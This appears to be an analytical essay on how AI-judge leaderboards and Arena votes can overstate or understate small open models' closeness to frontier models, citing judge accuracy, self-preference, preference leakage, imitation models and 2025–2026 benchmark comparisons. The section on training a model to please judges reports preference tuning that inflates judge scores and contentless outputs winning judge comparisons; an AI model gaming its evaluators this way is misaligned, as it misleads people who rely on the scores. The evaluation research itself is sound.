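| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest general-purpose models of 2024, failed on 43% and 36% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models from early 2025 that work through a problem at length before answering, did much better, but unevenly. Longer reasoning helps a judge check a program, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini got all 42 programming pairs right but only 67.5% of the 154 knowledge pairs.

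Judging these pairs was about as hard as answering the questions. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores were almost identical to each other. An older judge will therefore often fail to detect when a newer frontier model is right and a small open model is wrong.

A made-up example shows how this affects the gap. Suppose that on 100 prompts a frontier model is right and a small model wrong 30 times, the reverse happens 5 times, and the two are equally good on the other 65. A judge that always recognised the right answer would give the frontier model

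30 + 65/2 = 62.5 wins

which is a lead of about 89 rating points. A judge that picked the right answer only 60% of the time would give it

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 + 65/2 = 52.5 wins

and the lead would shrink to about 17 points. This judge has no preference for small models. It simply misses mistakes, which helps whichever model makes more of them. That is usually the small one, although an old closed model would benefit in the same way.

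Inconsistent verdicts also tend to shrink gaps. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested judges on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. When Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, its grades for single answers conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts in 23% of cases. In 15% of the small sets of answers they checked, its verdicts didn't fit any consistent order (for example, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A). Using the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts, not just the final verdicts, reduced these figures to about 15% and 4%. So part of this inconsistency comes from how operators use the judge and is fairly easy to remove.

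JudgeBench is still useful for telling newer judges apart. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used it to test 14 models that give a quick verdict without reasoning first, and their accuracy differed by up to 18 percentage points. The best were good enough to replace a frontier model that doesn't reason. Giving them a reference answer for each prompt greatly improved their judgments, bringing them close to a reasoning judge at about one-sixteenth of the cost. But on long texts, even the best were 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6, so a leaderboard's accuracy still depends heavily on which judge it uses.

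The pattern is similar for mathematical proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared AI judges with human graders on 200 proofs. The best cheap judges were not measurably worse than frontier models at deciding whether a proof should pass. They were somewhat worse at grading a proof's quality. Their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the frontier judges. Measuring the gap between two models depends more on these quality grades than on pass/fail decisions.

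### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Judges seem to have particular trouble with mistakes like their own. Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, but only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so the new pairs were probably a little harder in general.

The simplest form of this problem is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers. In Dubois and colleagues' comparison of three judges, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate about 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. But it also gave three other models win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only part of the difference is self-preference. Mistral Large still ranked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself.

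Self-preference alone doesn't help small open models. The judge on a public leaderboard has usually been a closed frontier model, so the bias helps that model and perhaps others from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes, so leaving the judge out of the ranking wouldn't fully solve the problem.

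Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 60% of ten-option questions right would choose the same option about 38% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they instead choose the same option 69% of the time, their similarity is (0.69 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.5. The actual measure applies the same idea to the probability that each model gives to every option.

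Goel and colleagues tested 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine AI judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

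In one case, the judge was Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had got 41% right and Llama 51%. The judge overrated both models, but it overrated the small Qwen model more, which put the weaker model ahead.

The nine judges were all open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the effect was stronger for the smaller ones, so it may be weaker for the frontier models that judge public leaderboards. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A frontier judge should therefore resemble other frontier models more than it resembles a typical small one, which would widen the gap.

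Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, can lead an AI judge to rate the small model too highly. It is a cheap way to improve a small model, and the strongest available model is an obvious choice for both teacher and judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have commonly used GPT-4 for both. The small model then picks up some of the judge's traits, and the judge scores it higher for them.

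The researchers tested this with three models that served as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. These student models had not been trained to chat before, which reduced the risk that they had already learned from another company's model. The teachers then compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

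Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge:

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges

The leakage is the average of this result over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50% and the leakage is 20%.

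| Teachers and judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two otherwise equal student models, a leakage of 23.6% means each wins about 62 of 100 comparisons when its own teacher is the judge. That is a lead of about 85 rating points, or roughly a year of progress at the frontier's 2025 pace. But the effect almost disappears between GPT-4o and Llama, so training on a judge's outputs doesn't always give a model an advantage over models with a different teacher.

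Small students seem to be affected more than large ones. Li, Sun and colleagues compared model sizes within three families, and the smallest model had the highest leakage in each. They suggest that very small models mostly learn recurring features, such as formatting. Removing such features weakened the effect. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style. Much of this favouritism is therefore a bias towards the style that the student learned from its teacher.

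The relationship between teacher and judge also matters:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

Choosing an unrelated judge should therefore remove most of the problem, but leaderboard operators often can't tell which judges are unrelated because most developers don't disclose their training data. The bias can also pass through an intermediate model. Training on the outputs of an open model that learned from the judge produces nearly as much bias as training on the judge's own outputs.

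There is less evidence of a large effect on real leaderboards. Li, Sun and colleagues studied three sizes of Vicuna, a model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. AlpacaEval 2 ranked them on average only 1.33 places higher than Arena did, a much smaller effect than the laboratory result. But three models are too few to settle the matter, and they learned from ChatGPT, not from the exact model that judged them.

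Leakage also depends on the training method. It averaged 23.6% when students learned to copy the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when the teacher chose between two answers and the student learned from its choices. Operators can reduce the judge's bias by calibrating it against a separate set of examples. On comparisons with human verdicts, this lowered a measure of GPT-4's bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3.

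### Training a model to please judges

Developers can also train a model directly to write answers that score well. In preference training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring model picks the best and the worst, and the training makes answers like the best one more likely.

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, does this by minimising

loss = −log logistic(β × (w − l) − γ)

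Here w is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the winning answer, and l is the same for the losing one. The loss is small when w is much higher than l. β sets how strongly the difference counts, and γ is a margin by which the winner should be ahead. Averaging per token keeps the method from favouring answers just because they are long.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. They also tested the models' math skills with GSM, a set of school-level word problems, and their knowledge with MMLU.

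| Test | Gemma 2 9B | After SimPO | Llama 3 8B | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1 | 72.4 | 26.0 | 53.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 40.8 | 59.1 | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| GSM | 87.4 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 57.4 |
| MMLU | 72.7 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 54.9 |

Tuning barely changed the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's mathematical ability or knowledge, yet on AlpacaEval 2 the tuned model scored well above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (55.0), Claude 3 Opus (40.5) and the much larger open model Llama 3 70B (34.4). Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo converts to about 133 rating points. Taken literally, that would put it more than a year and a half of progress ahead of the frontier of a few months earlier.

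The tuned Llama model did even worse on the tests with answer keys. Its chat score doubled, but its mathematics score fell by 21 points. Users noticed the loss after the release, and Meng and colleagues traced it to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At half that rate, the model kept about two-thirds of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 77.0 on GSM and 62.3 on MMLU. So preference training doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities, but a higher chat leaderboard score doesn't show whether it has.

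Feuer and colleagues found the same tendency in three preference-training runs on Llama 3 8B. Arena-Hard scores rose by 4.6 to 22.8 points. In the run with the largest gain, the score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while the average score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Safety improved in all three runs, but no measure other than Arena-Hard rose by more than 5 points.

The best reply is that people liked the tuned Gemma model too. Meng and colleagues submitted it to Arena, where it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original, and became the top model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They had used only automated measures during development, so this was a fair test of whether the improvement would carry over to human voters, and it did. They also hadn't trained the model on verdicts from AlpacaEval's judge, but had used a separate scoring model with similar preferences.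 Still, the model scored highest in the paper's AlpacaEval 2 comparison but ranked only 25th on Arena.

Preference training works on models of any size, and frontier developers use it too, but its effect on leaderboards was largest for small open models because anyone can download and tune one cheaply. As Feuer and colleagues note, researchers often demonstrate new training methods only on small models. An academic leaderboard therefore compares small models tuned with its judge in mind against closed models in their ordinary form. Researchers have even obtained high win rates from AI judges with outputs that had no useful content.

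### Judges that preserve the gap

The evidence above does not show that AI judges always make models look closer than they are. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to grade answers to 615 business questions. The tested models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so each judge graded a model from its own company. All three judges gave the same ranking and nearly the same relative spacing, with correlations of at least 0.999. This is some evidence against judges favouring their own company's models, but the correlations rest on only three models, all closed. They would also stay the same if one judge's gaps between models were twice as wide as another's.

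*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a German legal benchmark, offers better evidence because it includes open models. Six closed and six open models wrote solutions to 15 new law exam cases and 581 that a law journal had already published. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each solution from 0 to 100 using a rubric and an expert's reference solution.

| Model | New cases | Published cases | Published cases passed |
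|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 69.3 | 58.7 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 68.3 | 61.8 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (best open model) | 56.1 | 50.1 | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (small open model) | 42.4 | 39.8 | 13% |

On average, the open models were 20 points behind the leading closed models on the new cases and 16 points behind on the published ones. The best open model was 13 points behind the leader on the new cases, while Qwen3.6-35B was 27 behind. Some answers from the smaller open models hit a length limit, which may have lowered their scores by a few points but is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

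Nagl and colleagues also had five other models, two of them open, judge the new cases. Their rankings of the 12 models correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with the ranking by GPT-5.4-mini, the main judge. GPT-5.4-mini also didn't rank its own model family first, placing GPT-5.4 behind both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the new cases.

The mistakes that the judge penalised help to explain why the gap remained. Open models often wrote well-structured solutions that applied the wrong legal rules. A judge without a reference solution might well have rewarded the structure and missed the error, as in the experiments on style. The typical fault of the leading closed models was to write more than 2,000 words with little depth, and the rubric gave no credit for length. Judging on BenGER is thus closer to marking an exam than to the open-ended comparisons on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, so its results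 can't show that those leaderboards are reliable.

Its judge is also less reliable on text written by AI. On 45 solutions that people also graded, the judge's grades correlated with the average human grade at 0.76 for solutions by people and 0.64 for those by AI models. Only 15 of the 45 were by AI models, so the second figure is rough. The order of the models is therefore more certain than the exact size of the 20-point gap.

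## Do small open models that match frontier chat scores also match on harder tests?

The biases of AI judges would matter less if small open models with high chat scores also did well on tests with checkable answers. The model Vicuna-13B first made this a serious question in spring 2023.

### Vicuna and the 90% claim

Students and advisers at five universities, including UC Berkeley and Stanford, made Vicuna by further training Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The training cost about $300. On 30 March, the Vicuna Team (2023) announced that the model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

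The judge was GPT-4, which had also helped to write the 80 test questions. It saw ChatGPT's and Vicuna's answers to each question side by side and graded both out of 10. The team added up the grades and divided one total by the other:

Vicuna's share of ChatGPT's quality = 638 ÷ 693 = 92%

GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as highly as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

The percentage is misleading because even a useless model would score far above zero. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training and often ignored instructions, still got 513 points out of 800. By the same division, it had 74% of Vicuna's quality. GPT-4's grades also depended on which other answer it was reading. Vicuna's answers earned 704 points next to those of Alpaca, another early open chatbot, but only 638 next to ChatGPT's. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

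The team acknowledged some of this. It called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", said that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and listed reasoning and mathematics among Vicuna's weaknesses. But the figure spread more widely than the warnings. *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, an announcement by MBZUAI, one of the five universities, said that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's "subjective quality" and undermined the accepted view that larger models give better results. On the MT-Bench questions that Zheng and colleagues published that June, the same calculation, Vicuna's score divided by GPT-3.5's, gives only 80%.

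### What the imitation models had learned

Vicuna was one of several models that developers had trained to imitate ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models had acquired ChatGPT's abilities or only its style. They trained their own imitators from three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

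About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 as a judge showed the same trends but preferred ChatGPT slightly more strongly, so in this test it didn't favor the imitators more than people did.

The researchers also gave the models three tests with checkable answers: MMLU, a programming test called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts such as who sang a particular song. Imitating ChatGPT's conversations did not improve the models on any of them, and more imitation data didn't help. On Natural Questions the models got worse:

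| Natural Questions score | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| After imitating ChatGPT's conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After imitating ChatGPT on similar questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

The larger model started 11 points behind ChatGPT and finished 16 points behind, even though it had become a much better conversationalist.

The imitator had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the imitator with the most training data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, in a second answer, 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explain the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitator's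 is completely wrong. A crowd worker with no background in the subject would probably not have noticed. The researchers had already removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably.

For the third row of the table, Gudibande and colleagues trained the models only on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. So a developer can bring a small model close to a much stronger one on a chosen test fairly cheaply, and a score on that test alone would then overstate how much of the stronger model's ability has spread.

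The study tested only simple copying of answers, using base models that are weak by today's standards. It acknowledged that more elaborate training might do better, and that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions before. It also found that a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores, so small models might still catch up properly once developers had better base models.

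### Gaming-card models in August 2025

Two years later, there was enough data for Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI to compare many small open models with closed frontier models. They used four measures: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the Artificial Analysis index and the style-corrected rating on LMArena (now Arena). The LMArena rating comes from human votes, so the comparison can't directly show how AI judges behave.

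One small model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had exactly the same LMArena rating as o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, at its high effort setting:

| | Gemma 3 27B | o3-mini (high) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 1,363 | 1,363 | 1,367 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43 | 77 | 60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67 | 80 | 77 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 55 | 33 |

The two models in the first row remained close after the early voting, ranking 211th and 215th on the Arena (2026) leaderboard in November 2026. Yet o3-mini scored 34 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and more than twice as high on the index.

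That pair exaggerates the problem somewhat, because o3-mini was unusually weak in chat for its ability. OpenAI's earlier o1 had about the same GPQA score but a chat rating of 1,398. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison. It was only four rating points ahead of Gemma 3 27B, but it led by 17 points on GPQA-Diamond and 8 on the index.

The table also implies a lag for each measure. Google released Gemma 3 27B on 12 March 2025. The first closed model in the table to match or beat its LMArena rating was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22 October 2024, a lag of under five months. On the index, the first was GPT-4o, from May 2024, a lag of ten months. On GPQA-Diamond, it was Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, a lag of just over twelve months. The lag based on LMArena votes is less than half the lag on either of the other measures.

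A small open model can also lag further behind closed models in chat than on a harder test. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5 on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, three months after closed models first reached that level. But its LMArena rating was 1,258, below the 1,275 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That version is the oldest closed model rated in the table, so Phi-4's lag in chat was at least 18 months.

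The same calculation for some other models gives these lags in months:

| Small open model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba, November 2024) | 3 | 9 | 3 | 17 or more |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, December 2024) | 3 | 7 | 7 | 18 or more |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, March 2025) | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B, July version (Alibaba, July 2025) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
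| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI, August 2025) | 11 | 15 | 8 | 15 |

Each lag in this table is rough, because the closed models came out months apart. If Gemma 3 27B had scored one point lower on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag would have been 16 months. Still, the differences between the rows are too large to be explained by the gaps between releases. Phi-4 and QwQ-32B-Preview look close to the frontier on science questions and very far from it in chat, Gemma 3 27B shows the reverse, and the July version of Qwen3 30B has about the same lag on everything.

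The most likely explanation is that some developers trained their models to be pleasant in conversation, while others trained theirs to show strong reasoning on hard questions with definite answers. The scores alone don't prove this, but they do show that a fixed correction, such as adding six months to every lag measured in chat, would be wrong, because Phi-4's chat rating already made it look weaker than the harder tests did.

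The averages point the same way. Epoch AI fitted one trend line through the best small open models and another through the best closed models, and took the average distance between the two lines:

| Measure | Average lag of small open models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

Small open models were on average further behind the frontier in human votes than on the knowledge and reasoning tests. Chat ratings therefore did not overstate their abilities as a group in 2025, at least when people voted and the operator corrected for style. Small open models were also catching up faster in the votes than on the tests, gaining about 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80.

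Epoch AI based its estimate of 6 to 12 months on these four figures. Its warning about tuning for benchmarks fits the pattern, because the three measures with short lags all consist of or include well-known public tests. The three are not independent, since the index at that time included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. If tuning raised those scores, the true lag in 2025 was probably closer to 12 months than to 6. It's also possible that voters rewarded something that large models do better and exam questions don't measure.

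### Matched pairs from 2026

Small open models have improved a great deal since then. A model's name doesn't always show whether it is small, however. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, has an Arena rating of 1,476, only 51 points below the leader. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) puts the model's size at 320 billion parameters, and even its compressed weights would fill the memory of about six RTX 5090s.

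Google's Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April 2026, does fit on one card. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* sets its scores beside those of Gemma 3 27B:

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, April 2026 | 1,365 | 1,452 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 89.2 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service with tools) | 6.6 | 86.4 |

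An 87-point lead means that voters should prefer the newer model about 62 times in 100. That is a solid improvement, but readers couldn't tell from it that Gemma 3 27B failed nearly all of the customer-service tasks and the newer model completes most of them. Much of this jump comes from reasoning at length before answering, which Gemma 3 27B didn't do. Its high rating in 2025 didn't reflect how much it still lacked, and the rating rose only moderately when Google filled those gaps.

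Gemma 4 31B's match with frontier models in chat carries over to some harder tests. In November 2026 it ranked 84th of 427 models on Arena, just above Claude Opus 4.1 and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (95th) and GPT-5 at high effort (113th), all frontier models in the summer of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) measured 86 on GPQA-Diamond in its own test, slightly more than Google had reported. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 77, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84 and GPT-5 85, so Gemma 4 31B is level with the last two and ahead of Claude. On GPQA-Diamond it was nine or ten months behind the frontier, compared with a little over twelve for its predecessor.

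Coding gives a less tidy result. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* points out that Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B have nearly the same published scores on several tests: 85.2 and 86.1 on MMLU-Pro, 80.0 and 80.7 on LiveCodeBench, 84.3 and 85.5 on GPQA-Diamond. They are far apart on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in existing software projects. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, a copy of Alibaba's description of a later model, gives scores for both of them and for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed frontier model from November 2025:

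| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder projects) | 35.7 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 42.9 | 41.6 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| SkillsBench | 23.6 | 27.2 | 48.2 | 45.3 |
| QwenWebBench (AI judge) | 1,197 | 1,068 | 1,487 | 1,536 |

Only the last row comes from an AI judge. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the models write web pages, games, animations and similar things, a program displays the results, and a judge that can read both code and images assesses whether they are correct. The verdicts then become an Elo-style rating.

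Qwen3.6-27B's AI-judged score put this small model close to the frontier of five months earlier, and other tests support that result if Alibaba's figures are right. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, leads it by 49 points on the AI-judged score, which means Claude should win about 57 comparisons in 100. Qwen is within four points of Claude on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and slightly ahead on SkillsBench.

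The judge's ratings and the bug-fixing scores ranked the other two small models in opposite order. The judge rated Gemma 4 31B 129 points above Qwen3.5-27B, which means about 68 wins in 100 comparisons, but Qwen3.5-27B scored 23 points higher at fixing bugs. From Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.6-27B, the AI-judged rating rose by 419 points, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 2.2. The judge may well have been right about the web pages, but building an attractive page from scratch is a different skill from finding a fault in someone else's code.

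All these figures come from Alibaba, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. It used its own software to run the models on SWE-bench and corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and QwenWebBench is an internal test that outsiders can't repeat. Independent tests give some support to the Gemma results. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Gemma 4 31B three points below Qwen3.5-27B on its index, mainly because of weaker agentic performance, but slightly above it on a set of hard terminal tasks (36% to 33%). Both findings agree in direction with Alibaba's, but they don't confirm a difference as large as 23 points.

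The widest gap is between two of Google's Gemma 4 models. The 26B A4B has nearly as many parameters as the 31B but uses only about 4 billion of them for each token, which makes it much faster. In April its Arena rating was 1,441, 11 points below the 31B's, so voters should prefer the larger model about 52% of the time. The two are also within three points of each other on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. But on SWE-bench Verified the faster model scored 17.4 and the larger one 52.0, according to another of Alibaba's model descriptions, which Hugging Face reproduces.

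The faster model's score of 17.4 may be so low partly because the model worked poorly with Alibaba's software. But Artificial Analysis also found it clearly weaker, with 31 on its index against 39. A reader could not have predicted this gap from the votes or the exam-style tests.

### Where small open models have caught up

On exam-style questions in science, mathematics and programming, the best small open models now do about as well as closed frontier models did less than a year earlier. Both developers and independent testers report this, and even quite small models have improved. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, scores 69.4 on MMLU-Pro and 42.5 on AIME, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*. Gemma 3 27B, which is a year older and more than three times as large, scored 67.6 and 20.8.

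The best small open models have also come close to frontier models in agentic coding, though more of the evidence for this comes from developers. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026 and which can run on a gaming card, scored 52 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the same month, describes this score as third among all open-weight models and comparable with that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI.

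Such scores may be hard to reproduce at home. Artificial Analysis measured 28.8 minutes per task for Qwen3.8-27B at its highest effort setting, compared with a median of 15.6 for comparable models. Long reasoning also takes memory. Epoch AI estimated 15 gibibytes for 20,000 tokens of working text, which is half the memory of an RTX 5090, and Alibaba gave Qwen3.6-27B up to 200,000 tokens on SWE-bench. Newer designs need less memory per token, so 200,000 tokens probably take far less than ten times Epoch's figure. But someone with one card may have to settle for shorter reasoning and lower scores.

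Small open models have been slower to catch up on factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, subtracts marks for wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B scored −45 and Qwen3.5-27B −42, while DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger open model, scored −21. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B scored −20, presumably by guessing less often, so size doesn't fully explain the results. Still, the models that look strongest on reasoning tests give many wrong answers when they have to rely on memory, much as the imitation models of 2023 did.

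A match on last year's tests is also weak evidence of a match on this year's. By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index around harder work, including long professional documents and research tasks in a terminal. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* lists the model's score on the new index as 4, compared with a median of 10 for open models between 4 and 40 billion parameters. The model's April score of 39 was on the old scale. A score so close to zero can't show exactly how far behind the model is. But in the same month Arena voters still ranked it above GPT-5 at high effort, and readers of that ranking would have had no sign that it could do so little of the newer work.

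Harder tests can also mislead when developers pick which results to publish. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) looked at Inkling 2 Mini, a new open model with 26 billion parameters that beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. In the first independent test of real coding work, it ranked below Qwen3.8-27B because it read the code but didn't edit any files.

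## Do human raters give a truer picture than AI judges?

Developers validate judge-based leaderboards against Arena, where visitors compare models' answers and vote for the better one. This validation is useful only if the visitors' votes are a sound standard, and there are reasons to doubt that too.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Visitors to Arena enter a prompt, see answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and vote on the answers. Arena doesn't count votes cast while the models' names are visible, according to its *FAQ*. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

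Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, as Arena-Hard does with an AI judge's verdicts. If model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A ranks above C even if the two were never compared directly. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and the kinds of prompts don't change much over time.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company cleans the data by limiting the number of copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and drops users whose votes look arbitrary.

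People have some of the same biases as AI judges. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons of two. People voting in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. Models also did better if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both effects by adding a term for each to the statistical model it uses to calculate scores.

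Style control also adds a term to the fit, much as AlpacaEval's length correction does:

chance that a voter prefers A = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

LMSYS (2024) introduced it with four measures of style: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items.

When Arena first applied the correction in 2024, two cheaper closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most frontier models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, rose substantially, and the Llama model climbed to third on hard prompts. Style had therefore made small models look too good and the best open model look further behind than it was. Arena now applies the correction to its text ratings by default.

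But style control can't help a voter who doesn't know whether an answer is true. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. That seems too strong for prompts where voters can check the result, for example by running a program. The claim fits factual questions better, since crowd workers in 2023 were impressed by models that imitated ChatGPT but often got facts wrong.

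### The gap in votes in November 2026

Arena has separate boards for particular kinds of prompts. Hard prompts now account for about half of all text votes, and prompts about software and IT for a third. The table compares the top closed model with a large open model from Z.AI, and gives the place of one of the better small open models:

| | All prompts | Hard prompts | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
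| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | 1,527 | 1,547 | 1,549 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 1,476 | 1,501 | 1,516 |
| Difference | 51 | 46 | 33 |
| Expected wins for Gemini | 57 in 100 | 57 in 100 | 55 in 100 |
| Place of Gemma 4 31B (small open) | 84th | 81st | 76th |

Moonshot's larger open models come closer on the specialised boards. Kimi K3 is 31 points behind Gemini on Arena's hard prompts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 21 points behind on its software board. On all prompts, closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic hold the top fifteen places, with ratings of 1,493 or higher. The best open model is therefore between 34 and 51 points behind the leader.

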